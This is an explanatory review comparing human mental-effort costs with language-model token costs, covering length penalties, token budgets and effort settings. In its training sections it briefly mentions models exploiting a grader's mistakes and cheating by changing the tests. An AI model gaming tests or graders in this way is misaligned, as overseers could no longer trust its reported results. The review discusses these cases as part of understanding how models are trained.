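# Human mental effort costs and token costs in language models: where the comparison fails

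## Mental effort in people and token spending in language models

Mental effort is the work a person puts into thinking, and people tend to treat it as a cost. They tend to choose the task that needs less concentration, and within limits they will give up some reward to avoid the harder one. Language models, the systems behind AI chatbots, also do more work on some problems than on others, and this work is easy to count because it takes the form of text. Researchers have started to compare the two. In *Motivation in Large Language Models*, Nahum, Sklar and colleagues (2026) used ratings and incentives from human motivation research to study five older models. They treated response length as a rough sign of effort, as psychologists sometimes do with people.

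It can be hard to tell whether a psychological finding about human effort carries over to a language model. In the study by Nahum and colleagues, models that rated a task as more motivating also tended to write more on it, with correlations of 0.18 to 0.30, but some tasks need more text than others. A better test kept the task fixed and added a sentence in front of it. Sentences calling the work pointless made responses shorter and worse, while promises of money and other encouragements had mixed effects. Even the clear effect of the discouraging sentences is ambiguous, because "there is no point in trying hard" is close to an instruction to do less, and a model with nothing like motivation could comply with it. Direct comparisons of reasoning length with human response times have also given mixed results. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning*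 (2026) reports a match, but *Pseudowords as probes* (2026) found no general match on tasks with made-up words.

The judgement matters because in people, goals and competence are hard to separate. Goals decide where effort goes, and effort affects how well a person does. Frömer, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Expectations of reward and efficacy guide cognitive control allocation*, offered people either $0.10 or $1.00 for success on each trial of an attention test. People gave correct answers faster for the larger reward, and also when success depended on their performance rather than on chance. The differences were small, roughly 5 to 15 milliseconds, but nobody's ability was changing from one trial to the next. Stolicyn, Romaniuk and colleagues (2026), in *Computational Link Between Motivational Factors and Cognitive Deficits in Depression*, applied the same idea to depression, using a mathematical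 model to examine whether changes in motivation could produce the poor memory and attention scores common in the condition.

Whether language models are like this is an open question. If they are, a model's competence (how well it can do a task when it uses enough tokens) will be hard to separate from its goals. If they are not, developers may be able to retarget a model, which means giving it a different goal while keeping its problem-solving ability.

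### Three senses of effort

Psychologists often study mental effort through cognitive control. Shenhav, Botvinick and Cohen (2013), in *The expected value of control*, define cognitive control as the set of mechanisms a person needs to pursue a goal, especially against distraction or strong habits. Their example is the Stroop task, which Frömer and colleagues also used. A participant sees the word GREEN in red letters and has to name the colour of the letters. Reading is so practised that it happens by default, so the participant has to override it to answer "red". The colour of the letters hardly interferes with reading the word.

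Research on mental effort uses the word "effort" for at least three things, which Maramotti, Parr and colleagues (2026) distinguish in *Understanding mechanisms of voluntary engagement of mental effort using active inference*. Task demand is what the problem requires. In the Stroop task, for example, naming the ink colour takes more control when the word GREEN is printed in red than when the word RED is. Invested effort is how hard a person chooses to try. Maramotti and colleagues varied it without changing the task by asking 20 volunteers to do some runs "with maximum exertion" and others "as relaxed as possible". Felt effort is the experience of strain. Holton and Holton (2026), in *When do we experience effort?*, argue that it comes from resisting a signal such as fatigue, pain or frustration. Someone failing to fix a laptop feels effort while resisting the urge to give up, and stops feeling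 it after shutting the lid, even though they are still frustrated.

Mental effort in people and token spending in language models often rise together, so it is easy to measure one and draw conclusions about the other. There is also no agreed measure of mental effort. In *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Physical and Cognitive Effort*, Hack, Halperin and Wolff (2026) reviewed the usual measures, from pupil size and heart rate to self-ratings, and found no universal marker. They point out that performance is not a substitute, because a person can try harder without doing better.

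### Tokens, reasoning and effort settings

A language model generates text one token at a time, and each token is a word or piece of a word. A reasoning model is a language model trained to write intermediate steps before its answer. It may try an approach, check the result and go back. These steps can be far longer than the answer, and *The Reasoning Tax* (2026) reports that they account for a median of 94.7% of the cost across the reasoning runs it covers. They also take time, since response time is almost proportional to the number of tokens, according to *Large Language Models and their Awareness of Mechanics and Spatial Geometry* (2026). "Token cost" can mean money spent, time taken or reward lost in training, and one can change without the others.

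Reasoning models get much of their behaviour from reinforcement learning. The model makes several attempts at a problem, each attempt receives a score, and an algorithm adjusts the model's internal weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Mathematics suits this method because a program can compare the final answer with a known one and award 1 or 0. A second neural network can grade the attempts instead, but the model being trained may learn to exploit the grader's mistakes. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) recounts that the Chinese company DeepSeek avoided using such a grader for this reason when it developed its R1 reasoning model.

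A reward for correctness alone does not penalize length. Su and Cardie (2025), in *Thinking Fast and Right*, criticize models that write thousands of tokens to add 2 and 3. Developers can respond with a length penalty, a deduction from the training reward that grows with the number of tokens, or with a token budget, a limit on how many tokens the model may generate. Many also give users some control through an effort setting, an instruction such as low or high. OpenAI's settings run from none to max, and Google's Gemini has a similar control, as Wei et al. (2026) describe in *Exstill*.

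An effort setting is a fairly coarse control that leaves the underlying model unchanged. In *What Effort Level Should I Choose?*, Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026) looked at tasks that a model solved at every setting. On one software benchmark, the mean cost of such a task for OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol still rose from $0.27 to $1.24 with higher effort. They conclude that effort works more like a fixed multiplier on computation than like a budget that adjusts to the difficulty of the problem. Higher effort also changed how models worked. They spent more of their work on checking, and GPT-5.6-sol searched for ready-made solutions more often.

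Of the three senses of effort, a raw token count mixes task demand with something like invested effort, since a long proof takes more text than a short sum however hard anyone tries. Changing the effort setting on the same problem comes closer to what Maramotti and colleagues did with their volunteers. A token count is not evidence of felt effort, and it can also be a poor guide to the total work. With reasoning switched off, the smaller GPT-5.6-luna cost 4.58 times as much as at low effort on tasks it solved at every setting, because it took an average of 21.5 steps instead of 5.4 and had to process its growing history at each step.

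### Two objectives side by side

Shenhav and colleagues describe a person as choosing the amount and kind of control with the highest expected value of control, or EVC:

EVC(signal, state) = Σᵢ Pr(outcomeᵢ | signal, state) × Value(outcomeᵢ) − Cost(signal)

The signal is a setting of the control system, with an identity (name the colour, or read the word) and an intensity. The state is the current situation, including the task's difficulty and the person's motivation. Each outcome i, such as a correct response or an error, has a probability Pr under that signal in that state. Its Value is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of what the person can do next. Σ adds up probability times Value over all the outcomes. Cost(signal) is the effort cost, which grows with intensity. More control usually makes success more likely, but past some point the extra cost exceeds the extra gain, so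 the best signal is no stronger than that.

For a model, Su and Cardie give the simplest training reward with a length penalty. In slightly different notation it is:

R(x, y) = C(x, y) − λ × len(y)

Here x is the question and y is everything the model generates in response. C is 1 if the final answer matches the reference answer and 0 otherwise. len(y) is the number of tokens in y, and λ (lambda) is the penalty per token, which is never negative. Su and Cardie started with λ at 0.001, at which the penalty for a thousand tokens equals the reward for a correct answer.

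The likeness is clearest in the version of EVC that Stolicyn and colleagues use, where the value of spending an amount f of mental resources is:

U(f) = V₁ × P(f) + V₀ × (1 − P(f)) − η × f

V₁ and V₀ are what a correct answer and an error are worth to the person, η (eta) is the cost of a unit of effort, and P(f) is the person's own estimate of the chance of answering correctly with effort f. If a correct answer is worth 1 and an error 0, the formula reduces to P(f) − η × f. The model's reward, averaged over many responses to the same question, is the probability of a correct answer minus λ times the average length. The two expressions have the same form, with η in the place of λ.

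### What the shared form hides

The two costs differ first in who sets them. Trainers choose the size of λ, how it varies, when it applies, and even its sign. Su and Cardie also tried a λ that rose when the model's accuracy was above a reference level and fell when it was below, and by about the hundredth training step it had dropped to zero. *Apriel-Reasoner* (2026) describes a penalty that weakens on hard problems. The reward in *Think Dense, Not Long* (2026) penalizes length only when the answer is correct. *To Think or Not to Think* (2026) reverses the sign on questions where longer reasoning improves accuracy, so each additional token increases the model's reward. Experimenters can't set η in this way. Frömer and colleagues could decide whether a trial paid $0.10 or $1.00, but they couldn't choose their participants' effort cost, which psychologists can only infer from what people will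 do for a given reward.

Effort costs and token penalties also apply at different times. In the EVC theory, a person weighs the effort before and during a task, and can choose a new control signal when circumstances change. The penalty λ in Su and Cardie's formula applies only in training, after a response is complete, when the algorithm calculates the reward and adjusts the model's weights. When the finished model answers a user's question, the penalty no longer applies. The model keeps a tendency to write more or less, which seems more like a habit than a decision to spend tokens. Generating tokens still takes the user's time and money at that stage. A token budget can apply during use, as a cut-off.

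A harder question is whether the agent has an internal estimate of the cost of effort and uses it to decide. In the EVC theory, Shenhav and colleagues propose that one brain region, the dorsal anterior cingulate cortex, estimates the value of possible control signals, taking their costs into account. In the version by Stolicyn and colleagues, P(f) is also a belief and can be wrong, so people who think their effort makes no difference will hold back even when it would have helped. The language model's reward requires no such beliefs. A program checks the answer and counts the tokens, and neither λ nor the reward has to appear in anything the model reads.

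Some training methods do give the model a cue. *INTELLECT-2* (2025) put a target length in each prompt and reduced the reward for responses that were longer or shorter. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (DeepSeek-AI, 2026) used a stronger token penalty to train the lower effort settings, so the setting indicates which penalty applied. But a model could learn that "low" goes with short responses without estimating what a token is worth, and the formula alone doesn't show whether it makes such an estimate. Some of the same caution applies to people, who may behave as the EVC formula predicts without computing anything like it.

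### Three accounts of the human cost, and the checks that follow

The cost term in the human formula is partly a placeholder. *Toward a Rational and Mechanistic Account of Mental Effort* (2017) notes that most researchers agree mental effort is aversive, but that it remains unclear why people experience control as costly. On the intrinsic-cost account, which Shenhav and colleagues build into their formula, the mental operation itself is costly, whatever else the person could be doing. On the opportunity-cost account, which the psychologist Robert Kurzban and colleagues proposed and Holton and Holton dispute, the cost is the value of the best alternative use of the same time or mental capacity. On the motivational account, a version of which appears in *The effort hypothesis at the heart of the virtuous circle*, effort and how costly it seems depend on what people currently want and expect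 to achieve, not on inborn laziness.

Which account is right affects what a human finding implies for a model. A person who wants to apply one can check, in this order:

1. Where does the model's length cost come from: a penalty in training, a budget, an effort setting, or something else?
2. Does its effort allocation, meaning how it divides its thinking among problems and decides when to stop, resemble that of people?
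3. Does harder processing carry a cost of its own, when the number of tokens, the reward and the alternatives are all equal?
4. Does the model spend less on a problem when the same tokens could earn more elsewhere?
5. Does its spending follow what it is trying to achieve and its chances of success, or only the wording of the instructions?

The answers bear on whether an observer can infer a model's goals from what it uses tokens for, and whether developers can give it different goals without making it less capable.

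## Finding where a model's length cost comes from

A language model may stop after 500 tokens because long answers lost reward in training. It may also have learned from short examples, software may have cut it off, or the user may have asked for low effort. The token count can be the same in all these cases, but only some of them involve anything like a cost to the model. Before comparing a model with people, it helps to find out who made its tokens costly, and at what stage. Developers' technical reports often contain at least part of the answer. Raschka's *Controlling Reasoning Effort in LLMs* covers the training recipes of several open-weight models, whose trained weights anyone can download.

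### Rewards for correctness alone

DeepSeek trained R1 with one reward for a correct answer and another for putting its reasoning between the right markers. Neither reward depended on length. If longer attempts are right more often, this kind of training makes long attempts more likely. Raschka notes that R1 tends to write a lot even in response to simple prompts and has no built-in way to turn reasoning off. A long answer from such a model is weak evidence of effort in the human sense, because its training didn't reward using fewer tokens.

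Training can impose a time limit even when the reward ignores length. The company Reflection discarded attempts that ran past a deadline when it trained its Beam model, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). The median attempt took about 12 minutes, but roughly 2% took more than an hour. Discarding an attempt doesn't punish the model, but it leaves slow successes unrewarded, which could favour quicker methods. Beam's reward also includes a length penalty, so the deadlines weren't the only pressure on the model.

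### Length penalties

A length penalty explicitly reduces an attempt's reward according to how many tokens it uses, with a weight such as the λ in Su and Cardie's formula. The usual training algorithms reinforce the attempts at a problem that score above the group's average. If every attempt is correct, their scores differ only by the penalty, so training favours the shortest. If every attempt is wrong and the penalty still applies, training favours the shortest failure, which encourages the model to give up quickly on problems it can't solve. Beam's penalty does apply to failures. When a second model judges that an attempt has cheated, for example by changing the tests, the attempt loses its reward for correctness but is still penalised for its length.

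A uniform penalty per token ignores why a response is short or long. The *RecGPT-Mobile-V2 Technical Report* (2026) describes this problem for a model that suggests search queries. A response may be short because the user's intent was obvious, or because the model guessed a popular query without using the input. The extra tokens in a long response may be repetition, or they may include a step that the answer needs. The report also argues against rewarding an exact target length, because the model can fill the space with repetition.

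Some developers therefore vary the length penalty. *Video-FLAIR* (2026), which describes a video-reasoning model with direct, concise and deep answer modes, is unusual in publishing its constants. The penalty for choosing deep mode is 0.20 if the answer is correct and 0.05 if it is completely wrong. A further penalty grows with the length of the answer and with the share of attempts that solved the problem. In deep mode, at a reference length of 512, it is 0.25 if every attempt succeeded and 0.125 if half did, so the same amount of text is penalized more on an easy problem than on a hard one.

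The objective can change response length a lot. *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026) applied two objectives for shortening reasoning to the same small model, which started at about 3,700 tokens per response. One reduced that to 1,600–1,800 tokens and the other to 1,900–2,000.

Training can also reward or penalize the decision to stop, without any penalty on tokens. *Learning Native Reflection in Unified Models with Interleaved Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studied a model that makes an image, then checks and edits it over several rounds until it declares the image done. In one version of the training, declaring a wrong image done carried a penalty of 0.5. Another version, with the same starting model, prompts and random seed, added a bonus for stopping on a correct image and a penalty for editing one. This lowered the confidence at which stopping broke even from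 100% to 50%. The model began to stop too early: it declared 112 wrong images done, and final accuracy fell from 82 to 79. Someone who saw only the number of rounds might have concluded that the penalty for editing had increased, when most of the change was in the reward for stopping.

### How a price determines the best length

A simple example shows what a token price does. Suppose that a model's chance of solving a problem after t tokens is

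P(t) = 1 − exp(−t/s)

where s measures how slowly the problem yields to reasoning. After s tokens the chance of success is about 63%, and each further token helps less than the one before. If success is worth V and each token costs k, the expected reward is

V × (1 − exp(−t/s)) − k × t

One more token adds about (V/s) × exp(−t/s) to the expected value of success, and it costs k. The best place to stop is where these are equal. Solving for t gives

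t* = s × ln(V / (k × s))

The chance of failure at the best length is k × s / V. With s = 1,000, V = 1 and k = 0.0001, the best length is about 2,303 tokens and the model succeeds 90% of the time. Doubling k shortens the best length to about 1,609 tokens and lowers success to 80%. At k = 0.001, the value Su and Cardie started with, the best length on this problem is zero, because k equals the benefit of even the first token. If k is zero, there is no best length, because another token always helps a little.

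Harder problems have a larger s. With V = 1 and k = 0.0001, the best length rises with s until it peaks at about 3,679 tokens when s is also 3,679, where the model succeeds 63% of the time. It then falls, and at s = 10,000 the problem isn't worth starting. A short response can therefore mean that a problem was easy or that it needed too many tokens to be worth attempting.

The formula also depends on V and k only through their ratio, so doubling both the value of success and the cost per token leaves the best length unchanged. This will matter for inferring goals from lengths. Whether a length penalty used in training becomes the model's own cost is a separate question.

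### Effort settings that change the price

DeepSeek used a version of this reasoning to build an effort setting. According to *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash*, each training prompt began with an instruction giving the effort level b as a number from 1 to 100. The length penalty depended on that number:

length penalty = −min{C_max, k(b) × ℓ / L_norm}

k(b) = k₀ × exp(−(b − b_min)/τ)

Here ℓ is the number of reasoning tokens, L_norm is a reference length and C_max is the largest possible deduction. k₀ is the penalty coefficient at b_min, the lowest effort level used in training, and τ controls how fast the coefficient falls as effort rises. Raising the effort level b by τ divides the coefficient by about 2.7. The algorithm compares low-effort attempts only with other low-effort attempts at the same problem, so being less accurate than high-effort attempts doesn't count against them.

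The exponential has a convenient effect. The best length contains the logarithm of the price, and the logarithm undoes the exponential. The price of one token is k(b)/L_norm, and putting this in place of k gives

t* = s × ln(V × L_norm / (k₀ × s)) + (s/τ) × (b − b_min)

Only the last term contains b, so the best length rises in a straight line with the setting, by s/τ tokens per point. To continue the example with s = 1,000 and V = 1, suppose that a token costs 0.0002 at setting 25 and that τ is 25:

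| Effort setting | Price per token | Best length | Chance of success |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 25 | 0.000200 | 1,609 | 80.0% |
| 50 | 0.000074 | 2,609 | 92.6% |
| 75 | 0.000027 | 3,609 | 97.3% |
| 100 | 0.000010 | 4,609 | 99.0% |

Each step adds 1,000 tokens, though each improves accuracy less than the one before. If each step instead lowered the price by the same amount, the first would add fewer than 400 tokens and the last almost 2,000, which would make the setting harder to use.

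DeepSeek's derivation is slightly more general, assuming only that the benefit of further reasoning decays roughly exponentially over the relevant range. DeepSeek's published results fit one prediction of the formula, that length should rise faster with the setting on problems where further reasoning keeps helping for longer. Between settings 25 and 100, the average response on the mathematics competition AIME 2026 grew from 4,600 to 11,400 tokens, or about 90 tokens per point. On MathArena Apex 2025, a harder set, it grew from 29,100 to 86,100, or 760 per point.

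We can't tell from these endpoints whether the rise is linear, and DeepSeek doesn't claim that it has to be. The effort instruction can change the model's strategy directly, and tasks with several turns complicate the count. The length cost is also capped at C_max, so once a response is long enough to reach the cap, further tokens don't increase it.

Inkling, a model from Thinking Machines, has a similar control. According to Thinking Machines' *Thinking effort*, the user can set a number from 0 up to, but not including, 1, and the software inserts it in a system message, an instruction that comes before the conversation. The default is 0.9. Raschka explains that the developers combined this message in training with a cost per token that was lower at higher effort.

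### Token budgets in training

A token budget imposes no penalty up to a limit and a large one for exceeding it, rather than a small penalty for each token. Raschka describes how Moonshot trained its Kimi K3 model this way. On a simple task with a checkable answer, a correct response normally earned 1 and an incorrect one 0, but any response over the budget earned −1. A correct answer over the budget therefore scored lower than a wrong answer within it, so the model's best policy close to the limit was to guess.

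Moonshot trained a version of the model with a generous budget, for maximum effort, and then lowered the budget to train high- and low-effort versions. It did this separately for general tasks, general agents and coding agents, which gave nine specialist models. It then trained a single model, K3, to reproduce the behaviour of all nine, so K3's output length comes at least partly from imitating them.

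Moonshot's earlier Kimi K2.5 used a gentler rule. The *Kimi K2.5 Technical Report* (2026) warns of "length-overfitting", in which models trained under rigid budgets can't make good use of extra tokens later and cut their reasoning short on hard problems. Its remedy, called Toggle, switches between two phases every fixed number of training iterations:

- In the budgeted phase, a correct answer that exceeds the budget scores 0, the same as a wrong one. The rule applies only to problems on which the model's average accuracy has reached a threshold, so that it doesn't learn to be brief before it can solve the problem.
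- In the unbudgeted phase, the model can use the full token limit and the reward ignores length.

At the start of training, the developers set the budget for each problem at a chosen percentile of the lengths of the model's correct attempts. If they chose the 50th, half of those attempts would be at or below the budget. The budget then stays fixed.

Moonshot tested Toggle on an earlier model, K2 Thinking. Toggle shortened output by 25 to 30% on average with almost no effect on performance, and the model made fewer repeated checks and mechanical calculations. When Moonshot trained only on mathematics and programming, responses also became shorter on GPQA and MMLU-Pro, which test science and general academic knowledge. So a model can be brief in an area where its training never penalized it for using tokens.

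Training can also combine budgets and penalties. In Beam's training, the effort setting determined the budget for each attempt. An attempt that used up its budget ended there and got no credit for correctness, and a linear penalty favoured shorter answers among the rest. *LACONIC* (2026) sets a target for average length, from 1,000 to 2,000 tokens in its tests, and the training algorithm adjusts the penalty until the average settles near the target. The final penalty therefore results from the target and the training tasks, and is not the developers' judgement of what a token is worth.

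### Lengths learned from examples

A model can learn to be brief by imitating short examples, without any length penalty. NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra learned its medium-effort mode partly this way. According to Raschka, the examples came from GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model, running at its own medium setting. NVIDIA then refined the mode using reinforcement learning with length-based rewards, with about 2.5% of the prompts set to medium effort. Any length penalty behind the original examples would have been applied in OpenAI's training, and OpenAI hasn't published the details.

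NVIDIA also trained the model to answer from unfinished reasoning, by cutting complete reasoning traces off at random points and keeping the original final answers. Alibaba trained Qwen3 to switch reasoning on and off, using a mixture of examples with and without reasoning.

Imitation weakens the comparison with people, because a model that has copied short answers may only have learned what a medium-effort answer looks like.

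### Limits during use

Software can also end the reasoning while the model is answering a user. Qwen3's and Nemotron's software can both stop the reasoning at a chosen number of tokens and insert an instruction to finish, after which the model gives its answer. When the limit ends the reasoning, we can learn little about the model's choices from its length.

A subtler method changes the probability of particular words. *Fewer Tokens, Smaller Cache* (2026) describes software that scores each completed reasoning step. After a high score, it makes words such as "Wait", "Hmm" and "Alternatively" less likely in the next step, because they often begin a new line of reasoning. Someone who read only the output might think the model had become confident, when the software had made the model less likely to express doubt.

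Asking for brevity is less reliable than enforcing it. *Token-Budget-Aware LLM Reasoning* (2024) put progressively smaller token budgets in the prompt. Responses became shorter at first, then longer again once the budget was impractically small. With a budget of 10 tokens, the model wrote much more than with a reasonable one. Models trained on effort instructions may follow them better, but what a model does can still differ a lot from what the prompt requests.

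### The user's bill

The price users notice most is the one on their bill, which may never appear in the model's input. LLM Reference lists Inkling at $4.68 per million output tokens on Tinker, Thinking Machines' own service, and $4.05 on another host, Baseten. This difference doesn't make the model write less on Tinker unless someone puts the price in the prompt or trains the model to respond to it. Bills do influence training indirectly. For example, DeepSeek cites the cost of serving output tokens as a reason for adding its effort control.

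A bill is also a poor substitute for a token count, because prices vary by type of token. Doubleword, which hosts a compressed version of Inkling, charges $4.00 per million output tokens, $1.20 for new input and $0.20 for input it has already stored. *Token Reduction Is Not Cost Reduction* (2026) compared add-ons meant to reduce coding agents' token use. With one, costs fell while the agent gathered information but rose later in the task, offsetting the saving.

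### What to record before a comparison

Before comparing a model's lengths with human effort, a reader should write down:

- The exact model and effort setting, including the default if the user didn't choose one. Kimi (2026) launched K3 with maximum effort as its default, and DeepSeek's "low" setting is 50 on its scale of 1 to 100.
- What the training charged for: each token, going over a budget, stopping too soon, or nothing.
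- Whether the charge applied to wrong answers, had a cap, or changed with the difficulty of the problem.
- Whether the model faced this charge itself or learned from examples or other models.
- Any limit during use, and how many responses reached it.
- Which tokens the count includes. DeepSeek's penalty covers reasoning tokens, while a bill also includes the answer and the input.
- What the prompt told the model about effort, budgets or prices.

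Much of this is hard to find for the most widely used models. OpenAI hasn't disclosed how it trained the effort settings of GPT-5.6 or its open-weight models. Thinking Machines hasn't published Inkling's reward formula or the size of its token costs, and it is unclear whether the model also learned effort levels from examples. DeepSeek's description of its method includes a formula but no values for k₀, τ or the cap. Moonshot's description of Toggle omits the percentile, the accuracy threshold and the length of each phase.

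Without these numbers, a reader can tell that a higher setting meant a smaller penalty per token in training, but can't calculate the best length for a given problem or how far a model is from it. Doing so requires a model whose penalty per token is published, such as Su and Cardie's or Video-FLAIR, or one the researcher has trained.

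## Comparing how effort is distributed across problems and attempts

A model and a person can both spend longer on harder problems and still divide their effort differently. For example, a person might drop a hard puzzle after two minutes, while a model writes 20,000 tokens and still gets it wrong. We can compare effort across problems by checking whether the problems that take people longest also take models the most tokens. We can also compare attempts at the same problem by checking whether the long ones tend to succeed or fail. Most of the research concerns the first comparison.

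### Which problems take longest

*The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans* (2025) provides the best evidence of similarity. De Varda, D'Elia and colleagues gave people and reasoning models the same problems. They timed the people but counted the models' reasoning tokens, because a model's speed depends largely on the hardware (MIT News, *The cost of thinking*, 2025). Of the seven types of problem, arithmetic took people the least time and models the fewest tokens, and ARC puzzles took the most of both. In these puzzles, the solver sees pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns one into the other, and applies it to a new grid.

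Hu and Wang (2026) found, in *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial*, that the correlation between DeepSeek-R1's token counts and human response times averaged 0.57 within tasks and was 0.97 across them. The first figure compares individual problems, such as one sum with another, and means that human times account for about a third of the variation in token counts. The second compares the averages for whole tasks, so it rests on seven data points. It also partly reflects what the tasks demand, since an ARC puzzle requires a whole grid as its answer and a sum requires one number.

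The match also holds outside puzzles. Davidson (2025), in *AI reasoning effort predicts human decision time in content moderation*, found that reasoning length in all three frontier models tested predicted how long people took to make moderation decisions.

Token counts seem to track human response times only when a problem requires working something out. In *Pseudowords as probes*, Italian speakers saw a real word, such as *alcolismo* (alcoholism), and chose which of two made-up words, *enfi* or *mavinchi*, was closer in meaning. A second experiment used one made-up word and two real ones. DeepSeek-R1's token counts had no reliable correlation with human response times. OpenAI's o4-mini showed a correlation in one of four conditions (r = 0.28), but with eight tests across the two models, the chance of getting a result that strong by luck is roughly one in three. The models may have been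 close to guessing. Each model answered every question three times, and o4-mini gave the same answer all three times on only 16 to 32% of questions, compared with the 25% expected from coin flips. With just 50 questions per experiment, the study could also have missed a weak relationship.

Token use can change even when the problem hardly does. In *AI agents are sensitive to nudges* (2026), reasoning by Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro cost about three times as much when the choice had a default option.

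### What the critics dispute

Three critical letters followed in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, which had published the study.

Vankov, Adolfi and colleagues (2026) argued in *Correlations without causation do not support claims of human–LLM reasoning alignment* that if tokens serve a model as thinking time serves a person, changing the number of tokens should change accuracy. They ran OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b on six of the tasks with its reasoning removed and at its low, medium and high effort settings. Accuracy barely changed on five of the six. The model also wrote about as much for one-digit sums as for two-digit sums, though people took longer over the two-digit ones. Vankov and colleagues suggest that the training data paired harder problems with longer worked solutions, and that the model reproduces this pattern rather than computing more because a problem is hard.

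The accuracy result is less damaging than it looks because these tasks are easy for models, and more reasoning can't help much when a model can solve nearly every problem without it. In *Hán Dān Xué Bù (Mimicry) or Qīng Chū Yú Lán (Mastery)?* (Hu, Peng and colleagues, 2026), DeepSeek-V3, which has no separate reasoning stage, averaged 95.9% on six tasks from the same collection, while people averaged 85.5%.

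People can fail a similar test. *Metareasoning* (2025) reviews work on the cognitive reflection test, a set of short puzzles with tempting wrong answers. Most people who answered a puzzle correctly after time to reflect had already answered it correctly under extreme time pressure or while their attention was divided. They were still thinking during the extra time, even if it didn't change their answer.

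The point about sums is more serious, because a model that tracks difficulty should write more for harder ones. In their reply, de Varda and colleagues maintained that it does, and that the smallest sums are close to the minimum length. Hu and Wang checked this with a larger set of arithmetic problems, comparing subtraction with addition, three numbers with two, two digits with one, and sums that need carrying with sums that don't. The harder kind took more tokens in 47 of 48 comparisons. This is weaker evidence than the count suggests, since the 48 are the same 16 comparisons at three effort settings, and any system that writes out its steps will need more text to add three numbers than two. The carrying result is more informative. Carrying reliably slowed people down when the problem appeared in digits but not when it appeared in words, and gpt-oss-120b showed the same pattern in its token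 counts, though the smaller gpt-oss-20b didn't.

The second letter came from Yueqing Hu, the first author of both the distillation study and the one on effort settings. It suggested that a reasoning trace may be scaffolding, text that helps the model produce what comes next but doesn't faithfully record how it reaches the answer. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) describes independent research that supports this worry, in which 30 to 60% of open models' reasoning steps had minimal effect on their answers to maths questions. De Varda and colleagues replied that a trace's length can track the cost of human thinking even if the trace isn't faithful. That seems right, but it means the correlation can't show that each extra token did useful work.

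Dujmović, in the third letter, objected that two systems can behave alike without sharing a mechanism. A walker and a car both take longer on longer routes, but they move in different ways. De Varda and colleagues answered that the match is an empirical fact worth explaining, and Hu and Wang note that they place it at the level of what a problem demands, not of the steps used to solve it. For anyone who wants to apply a theory of human effort to a model, this is the most important objection, because those theories are about why people hold back or stop, and a ranking of problems by length provides little evidence about either.

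### Changing the effort setting, and copying another model

If the match depends on how hard a model is working, changing the effort setting should change the match. Hu and Wang tested gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b on six tasks at low, medium and high effort. The correlation across tasks was 0.893, 0.887 and 0.892, respectively. Within tasks, it ranged from about 0.24 to 0.91 depending on the task, but hardly changed with the setting. They conclude that the models learned during training how to divide their effort, and that the setting puts an upper limit on length rather than scaling it up or down.

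But the effort setting barely changed the lengths. On arithmetic the average was about the same at high effort as at low, and on longer tasks the difference was modest. Hu and Wang acknowledge that this makes it a weak test of whether the correlation holds, and their statistical tests for a change were inconclusive. A stronger setting might not have changed the correlation either. Sun and colleagues found that effort acts like a fixed multiplier, and tripling the length of every response, for example, would leave the correlation exactly the same. The result therefore shows that the ranking of problems is stable, but not whether the model adjusts its effort while it works.

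Hu and colleagues studied six smaller models that DeepSeek had trained to imitate R1's reasoning traces, a process called distillation. This training weakened the match between the models' token counts and human times. Within tasks, the average correlation was 0.34 for the distilled models and 0.53 for the same six models without distillation, even though distillation raised their average accuracy from 85.7% to 90.0%. R1's own average correlation with human times was 0.64. The distilled models wrote about as much as R1 overall, but they often didn't write more on the same problems. Within tasks, their lengths had a correlation of only 0.32 with R1's.

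Hu and colleagues attribute this drop to a fixed multiplier, with the distilled models writing about 2.44 times as much as the originals, whatever the problem. That can't be the whole explanation, since multiplying every length by 2.44 would have left the correlation at 0.53. The figure compares average lengths, adjusted for accuracy, so the multiplier could still vary a lot between problems. Part of the drop may also come from the measurement, because Hu and colleagues counted only the reasoning tokens for the distilled models but the entire response for the originals, which they had prompted to think step by step.

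Even with these doubts, the result is hard for either side to explain. If models got their human-like lengths simply by copying longer solutions to harder problems, the smaller models trained on R1's output should have shown the same match. But DeepSeek-V3 scored 0.56, not far below R1, so most of the match doesn't depend on the training that made R1 a reasoning model. A match found in one model may not carry over to a smaller one trained on its output, even if that training makes the smaller one more accurate.

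### Successes and failures on the same problem

None of this shows what a model does once it has run into difficulty. Han-yu Wang (not the Wang who co-wrote with Hu) studied this directly in *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (2026), reanalysing data released by de Varda and colleagues together with the original human data. The main test uses H-ARC, a collection of human attempts at 400 ARC puzzles. It covers 4,091 human attempts and six open-weight reasoning models.

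On these puzzles, a model's token counts correlated only weakly with the time people took, with correlations from 0.16 to 0.30. Wang also compared failed attempts with successful ones. People's failed attempts were slightly shorter, by 0.1 standard deviations on a logarithmic scale, while those of the four models with enough data were longer by 1.5 to 3.1 standard deviations.

This comparison has a flaw, because hard problems both take longer and fail more often. Suppose that ten people try an easy puzzle and ten try a hard one:

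| | Successes | Failures |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Easy puzzle | 8, at 60 seconds each | 2, at 40 seconds each |
| Hard puzzle | 2, at 180 seconds each | 8, at 120 seconds each |
| Average over both | 84 seconds | 104 seconds |

On each puzzle, the successful attempts took 50% longer than the failed ones. But the failed attempts have a longer average across both puzzles, because most of them were on the hard one.

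The remedy is a statistical method called item fixed effects. It gives each puzzle its own baseline and compares attempts only with others at the same puzzle. Wang's equation is:

log tᵢ = α + β × cᵢ + β_LRM × cᵢ × LRMᵢ + δ_agent + γ_item + εᵢ

Here tᵢ is the length of attempt i, in seconds for a person and tokens for a model. cᵢ is 1 if the attempt succeeded and 0 if it failed, and LRMᵢ is 1 for a model and 0 for a person. γ_item is the baseline for the puzzle, δ_agent accounts for some models writing more than others on everything, α is a constant, and εᵢ is the residual. β is the difference between success and failure for people, which in the example above would be the logarithm of 1.5, or about 0.41. β_LRM, the interaction, is how far the models' difference departs from the human one. Logarithms make it possible to compare seconds with tokens because both differences become ratios.

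Wang estimated the interaction at −0.66, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.81 to −0.50. When Wang fitted the two groups separately, people's successful attempts were about 27% longer than their failed attempts at the same puzzle, while models' failed attempts were about 31% longer than their successful ones.

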